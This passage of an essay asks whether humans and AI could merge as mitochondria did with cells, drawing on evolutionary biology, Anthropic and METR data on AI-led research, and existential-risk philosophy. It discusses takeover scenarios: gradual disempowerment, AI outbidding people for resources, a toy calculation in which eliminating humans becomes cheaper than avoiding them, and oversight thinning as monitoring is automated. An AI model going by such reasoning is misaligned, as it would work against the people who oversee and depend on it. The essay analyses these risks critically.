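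Estep believes humans and AI are already merging, because language models absorb human values as they learn from an enormous body of human writing. He expects later hybrids that need not look like people or be mainly biological. He does not describe either side as the host or the organelle.

Learning from human writing differs from the relationship in the merger model, because an AI trained on people's texts would keep what it had learned if those people died. Such an AI is closer to Doolittle's predator, which keeps genes from the bacteria it has eaten, than to a cell with a living bacterium inside it.

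| Version | Part played by AI | Part played by humans |
|---|---|---|
| Slonczewski, 2013 | Host | Mitochondria |
| Altman, 2017 | Partner, with no cellular role | Partner, or a starter that AI outgrows |
| Rainey, 2023 | Inherited device, closest to an organelle | Carrier, closest to a host |
| Rainey and Hochberg, 2025 | Informational centre | Reproduction, energy and bodies |
| Rainey, 2026 | Could take the controlling role of the nucleus | Could end up like mitochondria |
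| Agüera y Arcas | Recent part of a larger whole | Part of the same whole |
| Estep, 2026 | Gradually takes over control | Merge into hybrids, with no cellular role |

### Possible, likely and good

These writers claim that humans and AI could merge, that they probably will, and that they should. Each claim needs a different kind of support.

All of them hold that a merger is possible. Rainey makes the most developed argument, naming a mechanism and showing part of it working in bacteria. His argument is strong but limited. If human–AI pairs differed, had offspring and passed on what made them different, selection would act on them by definition. *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from his institute, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, similarly describes the 2026 paper as clarifying how such a transition could be recognised, and mentions a workshop on the subject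 planned for November 2026.

The claim that a merger is likely needs more evidence, since many things that are easy to arrange never happen. In 2023 Rainey wrote that such transitions are likely and might emerge without anyone intending them. His evidence was that devices already affect people's lives and that parents already hand down phones and subscriptions. This supports the claim that copying happens, but not that enough is copied, over enough generations, to make families with their devices a unit of selection. In 2026 Rainey calls the analysis speculative and mostly writes about what could happen. His best argument that a merger is likely is the business example, because competition gives companies a reason to copy their systems whether or not anyone wants a merger. That argument still depends on AI-run branches resembling their parent company more closely than ordinary branches do,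 and on keeping that resemblance through several rounds of copying. Altman and Estep say that merger has already begun, but they count influence and resemblance as merging, which makes the claim much easier to satisfy.

Altman and Estep recommend a merge. Altman called it probably the best case for humanity. Estep wants people to pursue it as a hedge against extinction and against the irrelevance he expects once AI surpasses people in nearly every activity that gives them fulfilment. Rainey does not recommend it and warns about manipulation and subordination. The press release on the 2025 paper, carried by the news service idw, includes the more optimistic remark that many great transitions involved a loss of autonomy yet produced "more complex and stable forms of organisation". However, that stability is a property of the whole organisation, whose parts are what lose autonomy.

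Estep presents merging as the lesser of two evils, so the argument can succeed even if merging is unattractive in itself. To work as a hedge, merging must leave humans safer than staying separate would in the cases where AI turns out badly. But people whose minds and institutions had merged with an AI system would be the most exposed if that system proved hostile or indifferent to them.

His policy advice adds to the risk. He recommends against unnecessary limits on the growth of AI's abilities and on communication that would let separate AI systems combine. He wants the major systems to join in one global architecture to end the competition between them. He admits that this architecture might pursue goals indifferent or hostile to human welfare, but he thinks an unthreatened system would have little reason to expand destructively. If he is wrong, no rival system would be left to oppose it.

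Governance matters both to people who are hopeful about integration with AI and to those who are worried about it. According to the summary in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, the outcome depends on whether societies steer the integration of AI towards cooperation. If so, nobody can use the history of cells to estimate how likely a merger is, because archaea and bacteria had no governments. Societies could forbid the copying of devices or require businesses to keep people in charge of decisions.

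### McShea's doubts about human transitions

Rainey's 2023 paper appeared in a journal issue on whether human societies have become, or are becoming, a new kind of individual. The editors, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), explain in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* that they placed a sceptical article at the end to emphasise that the field is "still largely speculative". That article, *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* (McShea, 2023), compares human societies with eukaryotic cells, multicellular bodies and colonies of animals such as ants.

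The first objection from Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, is that a human society may not be distinct enough for selection to act on. He defines an entity as a set of parts that are better connected to each other than to anything outside, and a cell clearly fits. But a person may belong to a family, a tennis club, a workplace and a school board at once, each with different people. He compares these overlapping groups to a box of chocolates that have begun to melt together.

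He also thinks that societies undergo only a weak kind of selection. Selection can act through growth or survival alone. An aspen can displace its neighbours by sending up new stems across a hillside, and a microbe that forms a tough cyst can outlast its competitors. But selection builds complex adaptations much faster when individuals have many offspring, because each one is a new trial. Societies mostly expand or endure, and few produce daughter societies. Rainey agrees with him on this point.

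Humans also divide labour differently from ants and cells. An ant may belong for life to a caste with its own body shape, and a liver cell does not turn into a nerve cell, but people specialise mostly through behaviour and can usually change jobs. McShea stresses that human societies have no separate reproductive class, so almost any small group that includes women could found a new society.

Finally, he looks for what he calls a complexity drain, a loss of parts in members that no longer need them. Cells in complex animals have fewer internal structures than free-living single cells, and some worker insects lack ovaries. He also counts the mitochondrion's lost genes. He finds little sign of a comparable loss in people. Human brains may have shrunk over the past few thousand years, but he regards the evidence as inconclusive. A person can survive alone in the wild, but as far as he knows,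 none of a person's cells can.

McShea's conclusion is more modest than the summary by the editors, Carmel and colleagues, who write that he gives reasons to believe that such a transition has not happened, is not under way and is unlikely to happen soon. McShea takes no strong position on whether societies have become individuals, and he expressly leaves aside the possibility of an unfinished transition. He suggests that either humans have not gone far in this direction and probably will not, or they have done so by a route unlike any earlier one. He admits that his evidence is mostly impressionistic and proposes measurements that could test it, such as mapping how people are connected.

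McShea does not discuss AI, and much of his argument does not apply to Rainey's proposal. He asks whether many people could become one society, whereas Rainey had already rejected a purely human version and proposes joining people to a different kind of partner. McShea's point about weak selection does not apply to a family with an inherited device, because the family reproduces in the ordinary way. His point about division of labour does not apply either, because a person and an AI system differ from the start.

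His doubts apply more strongly to the global system that Rainey and Hochberg describe. A system connected to everyone would be an extreme case of the melted chocolates, and with no others of its kind it could only grow or persist. The business example partly answers this, because in it AI gives companies the offspring they normally lack. But companies also share staff, customers and suppliers, and several may run on the same AI model, which raises his question again about where one unit ends and the next begins.

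The complexity drain is the part of McShea's argument that applies most directly to people who live closely with AI, as a sign to look for. He counts behaviours, as well as bodily structures, as parts, so lost skills would qualify if the loss came from selection on the larger whole and not simply from lack of practice.

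## Whether the conditions of the cellular merger hold for humans and AI

Humans losing skills to AI would match only one part of what happened to the ancestor of mitochondria. That bacterium also supplied something its host came to need, transferred copies of its genes to the nucleus, came to reproduce only along with its host, and ended up with little influence over how the cell runs. The merger model fits humans and AI only as far as their relationship has or could acquire these features.

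### What AI systems still need from people

The host came to rely on the bacterium for most of its ATP and for iron–sulphur clusters. AI systems rely on people for much more. People run the chip factories and power stations, repair the data centres, pay for the training and decide what the systems should do.

The best measurements cover a narrow part of this, the research that goes into new AI models. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of that work its Claude models do. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI does the work with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that AL4 accounted for under 1 per cent of the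 company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none had reached AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts AL4 at 1 per cent in March, so nearly all the rise took place in five months.

Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories, some nested, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models assigned the levels. If the models overrated Claude's part, the index is too high, and outsiders cannot easily check because the records are private. The 26 per cent figure also counts a task in full once Claude needs only a general instruction, but not at all while a person still directs it closely,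 so a modest improvement across many tasks could produce a large jump.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked inside Anthropic between August and October to study how using AI affects the speed of the company's AI development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks about 80 per cent of the acceleration comes from the use of AI, but regards that share as very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use the models as assistants. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder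 of Anthropic, summarises METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model gave a much higher figure: they thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, but part of the gap could be real. Under Amdahl's law, the slow steps of a process limit its overall speed however fast the other steps become. If staff did a fraction p of their work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old pace, their overall speed would be multiplied by 1/(1 − p + p/12). This equals 1.9 when p is about 0.52, so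 a twelvefold gain on half the work would not quite double the overall pace.

People are often the slow step in work done with AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes human review of code as the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input.

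These delays make human judgement more valuable, since everything else has to wait for it. They also give engineers a strong reason to do without it, because the same sessions would take a fifth of the time if the agents never had to wait. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with a simple model in which AI takes over a growing share of all tasks. In the model, wages rise at first, then collapse before AI can do everything. High demand for human judgement in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that the demand will last.

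None of these figures covers physical work. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new methods would hold up progress over the following 12 months, though it had little confidence in this. If METR is right, people are supplying enough chips and electricity, but that does not mean AI could manage without those people. Anthropic thought energy and chip shortages were unlikely to slow AI down, because it saw no sign of progress levelling off. That judgement is also about how fast AI improves, not whether it could run its own power stations.

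AI will need some human contributions for longer than others. OpenAI hopes to have a model that can advance AI research by March 2028, and if it succeeds, human judgement in research may be among the first things that AI can do without. AI will probably need people's physical work for longer, because someone has to build and maintain every robot that replaces an electrician, whereas a company can copy a trained model at little cost beyond the computing power to run it. To do without people altogether, an AI system would need machines that could mine materials, make chips, generate power and build more machines, all without human help, and no such chain of production exists. Every AI system would currently stop working without people, which is the best argument that they contribute something essential. The best reason not to rely on this argument is that companies are spending heavily to end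 that dependence.

### Copying a skill and moving a gene

Gene transfer to the nucleus began with copying, and the mitochondrial copies decayed later. Skills enter AI models in a similar way. A model can learn to program from code people have written, and the programmers know as much as they did before. Any loss would come later, if people have less reason or opportunity to keep the skill.

Anthropic's hiring shows how such a loss might begin. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* describes a study by four researchers, two of them economists at the company. Between early 2025 and 2026, junior staff fell from 27 to 9 per cent of technical hires, and from 21 to 14 per cent of technical employees. In April, about a third of the managers of machine-learning teams said they were hiring less because of AI. But the company had tripled in size in a year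 and its technical hiring still grew, so the number of junior hires may not have fallen. It would have stayed the same if technical hiring had also tripled.

A smaller share of beginners could still matter later, because most experts start out doing routine work. Kulveit and colleagues call the general problem anticipatory disinvestment. Firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes the takeover more likely.

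Other companies report something similar. Anthropic interviewed 58 of its customers for a study published in November 2026, which HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* (2026) summarises in Japanese. Employees had lost their jobs to automation at only two of the firms, but about two-thirds had hired less because of AI, while ten had hired more. At one law firm, AI had begun to write some first drafts, so junior lawyers had fewer chances to learn by drafting. The firm responded by having junior and senior lawyers correct the drafts together.

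People can relearn a lost skill from a teacher, a book or even the model that copied it, but genes almost never move from the nucleus back to the mitochondria. Human dependence on AI should therefore be easier to reverse than the bacterium's dependence on its host, if people notice the loss in time and still want the skill.

A more serious problem with the comparison to genes is where the work gets done. When a gene moved to the nucleus, only the instructions moved, and the mitochondrion kept respiring with imported proteins. A model that has learned to write code writes the code itself, and programmers get nothing back that keeps them working. To match the cell, AI would have to take over the instructions for human work and leave people to carry it out, as when software directs a warehouse worker to the next shelf. Rainey's self-copying business fits this pattern, but Anthropic's index mostly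 measures work that passes from people to the model.

Cells also had no way to look for a substitute. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* could lose the mitochondrion only because they had happened to acquire bacterial genes for its last essential task. Engineers can choose a human contribution, build a replacement while people continue to do the work, test one version after another within months, and switch over when one is good enough. By Kay and colleagues' dates, the archaeon and the bacterium had at least 400 million years between the start of their partnership and the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes. AI may both depend on people and change them for only years or decades, which is little time for a dependence like the cell's to develop.

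The best argument on the other side is that people find new work when machines take over the old. At Anthropic, the share of interactive AI sessions that staff devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026, according to Business Today. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this pattern will continue. Calculators took over arithmetic but left people to decide when to use them, whereas AI can increasingly make that decision too. Supervision work would also disappear if a system reached AL5.

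### What would tie the two fates together

A mitochondrion has descendants only if its cell does, but a company can train a new AI model and run as many copies as its computers allow, whether or not the model's users have children. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a human expert needs years of training and cannot be copied, while an AI system can be copied for the cost of the computing.

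In the earlier model of harmful strains, v is the share of spread that comes through the host's offspring, and for AI systems it is close to zero. Suppose it were 1 per cent, and a change to the system raised its spread to other users by 1 per cent (b = 0.01). The model's limit on harm, (1 − v)b/v, would then be 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 0.99, so the change would increase the system's total spread even if it left existing users with almost 99 per cent fewer children.

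That result leaves out the people who choose which systems to run. Nobody would knowingly buy a product that did so much damage. But buyers' judgement then has to provide the protection that shared descent provides in a cell, and it does not protect against harm that buyers fail to notice or that falls on someone else.

AI might instead depend on humans for money. An AI company needs paying customers to fund its next model, so a model's successors depend on those customers staying alive and solvent. Leeks and colleagues' model gives this idea some support. In it, identical endosymbionts that gain from their host's survival can help it fully without shared descent, and copies of one AI model are also identical. But the customers may be firms. If firms came to need few employees, AI systems would depend on firms surviving, and people could fare badly without AI companies losing revenue.

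People's spending power depends on their work. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures showing that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy and that about 60 per cent of national income goes to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, that income would no longer go mainly to workers, and fewer of them could be the customers on whom the models depend. Unless governments redistributed the income, this financial tie between people and AI would weaken as people contributed less.

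The tie between culture and humans was more like the one between the merged cells. Ideas and customs could survive only in human communities, so those that ruined their communities tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues think that this limited how harmful a culture could become, and that the limit weakens once AI systems can create and pass on ideas among themselves.

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model of how phrases and ideas spread among people and language models. In its equations, an idea that stops circulating fades from memory at a rate α, which is larger for people than for language models. If α were 1 per year for people and 0.1 for models, memory of the idea would halve in about eight months among people and about seven years among models (0.69/α). These rates are only illustrative, and the model has not yet been fitted to data,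 but it gives a reason to expect ideas to outlast human interest in them.

Solé and colleagues accept that humans and AI could go through a major transition, but only with mechanisms that align their incentives and suppress conflict between them. Otherwise they expect harmful dependence or a loss of autonomy. Rainey's inheritance rule would be one such mechanism, but no country has adopted it. Nothing currently makes an AI system's continued existence depend on its users' descendants.

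### Whether the abler partner governs

The bacterium supplied the energy, but control of the cell went mainly to the archaeon's genes, which handle information. This depended more on numbers than on ability, because a cell had many mitochondria but only one nucleus.

AI's abilities lie mainly in handling information, which is the role that brought control in the cell. AI may therefore not end up subordinate to people, even though the partner that brought the new ability to the cell did. People are also at a disadvantage because skills pass from a great many of them into a few models, and a model keeps what it learned when a person retires or dies.

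People have powers that no mitochondrion has. They own the AI companies, write the laws and can switch off the electricity. They also design the checks on AI systems and judge the worst cases, but software does almost all of the monitoring. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor screens every action that agents take on the main platform. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human.

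Solé and colleagues suggest that control depends less on intelligence than on whether the human can still correct the system. They call a closely joined human and AI "regulated" when the person can monitor, interpret and constrain the combined system. If the person becomes less able to do this while the two remain closely joined, the pair becomes "dysregulated", and mistakes grow instead of being corrected. Their example is a lonely person who becomes too attached to a chatbot that always offers encouragement. Such a person can be intelligent. The same distinction applies to a company whose managers still sign off decisions they no longer have time to understand.

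Capability therefore does not determine who governs, in cells or in companies, but it does affect who can check whom. A person can supervise a more capable system only while its work is easier to check than to do. Anthropic's trouble keeping up with code review suggests that checking the work can already be harder to speed up than doing it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without human work. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives it a reason to educate its citizens and listen to them, and even autocrats need some cooperation. In South Korea and Taiwan, they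 think, the need for an educated population helped bring about democracy. If AI did the work, governments would have less reason to care what their citizens wanted.

Competition would push companies to let AI make decisions, because a company that had people approve every decision would lose ground to one that didn't. Its rivals could then spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, making it harder for voters to protect human jobs by law. Each institution might have resisted alone, but pressure on one weakens the others. In the mild version of this outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people remain well off but direct a shrinking part of the economy.

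Suppose people's spending grew by 2 per cent a year, while spending directed by AI started at a tenth of that amount and grew by 20 per cent. AI would direct more spending than people after about 14 years. After 30 years, people would be spending about 80 per cent more than at the start, but their share of the total would have fallen to about 7 per cent, which they could not tell from their own bank accounts.

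In absolute disempowerment, the severe version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials, and people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks rich. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

Most eukaryotes need their mitochondria, but mitochondria have little influence because they cannot withhold ATP to bargain for better treatment. States have to take some notice of the workers and taxpayers they need because those people can refuse to cooperate. A partner that is needed is protected from removal, but it has influence only if it can refuse to cooperate. Humans could remain useful to an AI-run economy and still lose control if each person depended on the system too much to refuse.

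In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that makes matters worse. He finds it implausible that societies would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People react to what they believe is coming, whether or not they are right, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can make depositors empty a sound bank. He expects protest, political conflict and differences between countries to redirect the process. He also thinks fear of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology itself does, a break he calls a "social singularity".

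Kulveit and colleagues had thought resistance might fail because companies would use their growing wealth to oppose it and states could use AI to influence what people believe. Jedlička makes a good case that the process would be less smooth than they describe, but conflict need not end in people's favour. One of his own examples is the development of weapons from muzzle-loading guns to nuclear bombs in about a century. People made choices at every step, but competition between states still drove them towards weapons that endangered everyone.

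Some opposition of the kind Jedlička expects has appeared. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while the head of the chip maker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. METR finished its work at Anthropic less than two months later, too soon to show whether the call would have any effect. It found that AI development there had nearly doubled in speed. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument about competition better than Jedlička's hopes for resistance, but the finding mostly concerns the year before the call.

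Other replies accept the argument. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a forum post, adds that people's growing dependence on AI is a reason to expect the loss of influence to come sooner and be harder to reverse. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees that the problem is serious and knows of no good solution. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. They say that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, because the pressure toward disempowerment comes from competition between institutions.

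### People as a backup

One suggestion is that even if AI stopped needing human work, it might keep people as a biological backup. Humans lived for most of their history without electricity, so some might survive a disaster that destroyed computers, such as an extreme solar storm, and could eventually build new ones.

Humans could serve as a backup for AI only if a disaster spared them and the survivors could rebuild the technology. A merger would probably involve people losing skills such as making chips or running a power grid, and without those skills they would be a poor backup. An AI system could also protect itself in other ways, such as storing copies in sealed bunkers with machines to restart them.

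Keeping people as a backup has little value if disasters are rare. If one occurs every thousand years on average, and people would restore the AI one time in ten, keeping them would be worth a ten-thousandth of the system's value each year (1/1,000 × 1/10). If bunkers already covered nine-tenths of the cases that people could handle, people would add only a tenth of that. This might still justify keeping people if the system were very valuable, but a few thousand in a protected settlement might do the job as well as eight billion.

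Cells offer little support for the idea that AI would keep humans as a reserve. Yeast can live without respiration, but it keeps mitochondria that respire because it regularly encounters conditions in which respiration helps, and natural selection removes cells that have lost it. A reserve needed only once in thousands of years would decay between uses. An AI system could plan further ahead than natural selection, so people might have a better chance of being kept than an unused gene, but that would depend on the system's foresight rather than on anything in the merger.

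### Mutualism between powerful agents

Another argument is that people and an AI system with different goals would probably cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other, as most species do. Few pairs of species fight until one is gone. Farmers and bees cooperate, swimmers and jellyfish avoid each other, and most species take no notice of each other. Greater ability would make it easier for AI to destroy people, but also easier to cooperate with them or keep out of their way. AI systems can already talk to people, which would also help with cooperation. People might hire ants to inspect narrow pipes if they could explain the job.

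The argument is right that conflict can harm the stronger side. A weaker group can often do enough damage to make a stronger one leave it alone, and people can still shut down the data centres on which every AI system runs. But the evidence from other species is less reassuring than it looks, because a survey of living species leaves out the extinct ones. A stronger species can also kill a weaker one through indifference. People cleared rainforests for crops and cattle with no wish to harm the animals that lived there, but many of those animals lost their habitat.

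The resources an AI system needs for peace and for conflict also don't have to fall at the same rate as it becomes more capable. Suppose avoiding people takes 10 units of resources and eliminating them takes 100. If greater ability cuts the first number to 5 and the second to 1, elimination becomes the option that takes fewer resources. The second number could easily fall faster, because much of it comes from people's ability to fight back, which matters less as the gap in ability widens.

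A person who is worse at everything can still gain from trade with someone better, but for cooperation to last, the weaker party's work must also cover its upkeep. Farmers keep bees because they have no cheap substitute for pollination, and they gave up most of their working horses once tractors could do the same work for less. Kulveit and colleagues apply this point to people, arguing that if AI systems could use land and energy more productively, the economy would tend to move those resources away from human needs.

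So mutualism is most plausible while people are both useful to AI and dangerous to provoke. Even if it lasted, it would support coexistence more than merger. Bees, for example, still reproduce as bees, and neither they nor farmers have become parts of a larger organism.

### The conditions in late 2026

| Condition | In the cell | Humans and AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partner supplies something the other needs | The bacterium came to supply ATP and iron–sulphur clusters | People supply chips, power, physical work and judgement | Met |
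| The other partner cannot easily replace it | Only a few known lineages have lost their mitochondria entirely | AI is taking over research tasks quickly, while physical work will probably take longer | Partly met |
| Copies of one partner's abilities collect in the other, and the originals decay | Most of the bacterium's genes moved to the nucleus or disappeared | Models copy human skills and some firms train fewer beginners, but people can relearn | Partly met |
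| The copies help the original partner go on working | The cell sends proteins back into the mitochondrion | Models mostly do the work themselves | Unmet |
| Both partners reproduce together | Mitochondria pass to the cell's offspring | Companies copy AI systems whether or not their users have children | Unmet |
| The partner that holds the information governs | The nucleus controls most of the cell | People own and regulate AI, but software does most of the monitoring | Partly met |

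## Whether becoming a component counts as survival

People who agreed on every fact about a merger between humans and AI could still disagree about whether humanity had survived it. The same is true of the mitochondrion. Its lineage continues in nearly every eukaryote, but it has lost most of its genes and cannot live outside a cell.

### Six ways to score the mitochondrion

Mitochondria pass the test of unbroken descent because each one came from the division of an earlier one, in a line that goes back to a free-living bacterium. But every living cell has an unbroken line of ancestors, so passing this test only means that the line has not died out.

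Measured by copies of its DNA, the bacterium that became the mitochondrion has done well. If a person has three trillion cells with a nucleus, each containing 1,000 copies of mitochondrial DNA, that makes three quadrillion copies per person and about 2.4 × 10^25 in eight billion people, without counting other animals, plants or fungi. This does not show that the bacterium's line did better inside the archaeon than it would have outside, because its free-living relatives are also very numerous.

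The share of the bacterium's genes that survive depends on whether the ones that moved to the nucleus count. If the bacterium started with 3,000 genes, the 37 in human mitochondria are about 1 per cent of them. Counting the transferred genes raises the share, but genes can survive even when the organism they came from doesn't. Doolittle's single-celled predator, for example, may carry genes from bacteria that it digested.

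Mitochondria have kept the functions that the cell uses, such as respiration, but not those needed for life outside it. They also have some influence over the cell, since they can trigger its death by releasing a protein called cytochrome c. But nuclear genes encode both that protein and the main proteins that control its release.

| Measure | The mitochondrion's record | Has the bacterium survived? |
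|---|---|---|
| Unbroken descent | Every mitochondrion comes from an earlier one | Yes |
| Number of copies | Hundreds to tens of thousands per human cell | Yes |
| Genes kept | 37 in humans, or more if genes in the nucleus count | Barely |
| Functions kept | Those the cell uses | Partly |
| Ability to live alone | None | No |
| Influence over the whole | Slight | Barely |

The archaeon does better on genes and influence, but its descendants nearly all need mitochondria, so it too lost the ability to live alone.

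### Why people need a different test

Biology does not determine which of these measures matters most. The choice hardly matters for the bacterium, which has no nervous system and no known experiences or plans. Biologists speak of its "interests" only as shorthand. Some environmental philosophers, such as Paul Taylor, have argued that every living thing has a good of its own, but even on that view, the bacterium was not disappointed to lose a gene and had no hopes for its descendants that the merger could frustrate.

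People have lives that can go well or badly for them, plans, and a political standing that lets them vote, own property and refuse orders. A merger could take these away even if the human lineage continued. Cattle show how misleading descent and numbers can be as measures of success for animals that can suffer. Their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627, while there are now about 1.5 billion cattle. By these measures, cattle are among the most successful large mammals on Earth, whatever their lives are like.

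The measures also apply to lineages, whereas people care about individuals. A family line could continue for a thousand years while each of its members lived in misery. So deciding whether a merged humanity had survived in a way worth wanting requires a view about what makes the human future valuable.

### Survival and existential catastrophe

Philosophers who study the worst possible futures want to include disasters that leave people alive, so they have had to decide which kinds of survival count as disasters. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential to develop well. He describes four ways this could happen. Humanity could die out before reaching technological maturity, which he defines as close to the greatest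 economic productivity and control over nature that is feasible. It could survive but never reach maturity. It could reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reach it in good condition and ruin its prospects later.

If humanity lived on inside an AI system, it would not be extinct. It would probably not be stuck at a low level of technology either, since the AI would keep developing technology. Bostrom's flawed future is the closest match. He calls a flaw irremediable if nobody can feasibly fix it, and dismal if the future realises only a small part of its potential value. A merger as complete as the mitochondrion's would almost certainly be irremediable. Bostrom acknowledges that whether it would be dismal is a moral question.

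He defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, because he sees no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what people have reason to value. He adds that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might itself be a catastrophe. AI systems built on Earth could be part of humanity in this sense, so a future that they controlled might fulfil humanity's potential. His example of a flawed future is one in which machines without conscious experience replace people, leaving great wealth and nobody to enjoy it.

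The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice* (2020), he divides such catastrophes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation continues but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". According to *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, a forum post about his definition, Ord focuses on humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons. If humans created a new kind of moral agent, he would include them too.

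An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists Ord's three kinds of dystopia: those that nobody wants, those that some people want and the rest have to live in, and those that most or all people want. People who were content as components of an AI system could therefore still be living in a dystopia if their future had lost most of its potential value.

Whether a bad merger counts as an existential catastrophe depends largely on what "potential" means. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a dictatorship that rules the whole world and has a 1 per cent chance of falling. Suppose a free future is worth 100 units and a future under the dictatorship is worth 5. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, it remains 100, so nothing has been lost. If it means expected value, it is now only about 6 (0.99 ×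 5 + 0.01 × 100). Greaves thinks the dictatorship should count as a catastrophe, and therefore prefers the expected-value definition. By the same reasoning, a bad merger would still be a catastrophe even if there were a slim chance of escaping it.

A gradual merger creates a further difficulty, because it could destroy most of the future's expected value without any one year looking catastrophic. If each year's changes reduced that value by 3 per cent, about 78 per cent would be gone after 50 years (1 − 0.97^50). One definition Greaves considers avoids this problem by comparing the expected value at two dates, however many small steps lie between them.

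Greaves also agrees with Bostrom that the species itself is not what matters. She argues that if another kind of being replaced *Homo sapiens*, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, as long as the new beings had the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. Even a takeover by AI without feelings might not be a catastrophe if the AI later created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

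### If people would gain by it

Altman and Estep recommend merging partly because they fear the alternatives. Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* makes a more ambitious case for giving up individuality. It discusses human minds joining one another through technology, rather than joining an AI, but it offers the most careful arguments available that a person could gain by becoming part of something larger.

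They describe two ways minds could join. In rational unity, people share beliefs, plans and intentions closely enough to act as one agent. In phenomenological unity, people share the same experiences, perhaps through devices that link their brains. Both come in degrees. Couples and companies already have some rational unity, while in the most extreme case individuals would merge so completely that nobody could separate them again.

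Danaher and Petersen argue that greater unity could bring people more intimacy and let them solve harder problems. Large teams already write scientific papers that no single member fully understands, and a cure for cancer matters more than who finds it. Unity might also make people less selfish. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a person's identity over time consists only of overlapping memories, intentions and other mental states, and he felt closer to other people once he believed this. A joined mind could also outlast its members' bodies, as companies outlive their founders.

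The philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives a reason to doubt that people can shed individuality so easily. Each human body has many competing motives but can do only one thing at a time, so a person has to settle on one course of action and act as a single agent, whatever the metaphysics of identity. Danaher and Petersen reply that this is true only with present technology, and Korsgaard accepts that limit.

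Danaher and Petersen's defence supports the merger model much less than it supports a shared mind. They think people can consent to joining a hivemind but cannot properly consent to slavery, because a slave loses freedom while keeping the sense of being a separate person. If a person dissolved completely into a larger mind, no separate person would remain to be unfree. But a human component of an AI system could easily keep a separate mind, as the workers in Rainey's self-copying business would. If such people could not leave, their position would be closer to the slavery that Danaher and Petersen reject.

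Danaher and Petersen also insist on consent, and suggest that people try moderate forms of unity before any irreversible step. A child who inherited the family's AI system would not have chosen it, and if the change happened through thousands of separate decisions by companies, no one would have agreed to all of it.

Someone who welcomes merger could reply that people often accept a subordinate place when they gain enough from it. Many employees, for example, would rather follow instructions for pay than run their own business. If merging made people healthier, richer and safer, they might reasonably choose it for the same reason. But employees can resign, whereas mitochondria can't leave their host cells and live independently, so the comparison works only if people could leave the merger.

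### If nobody could change course

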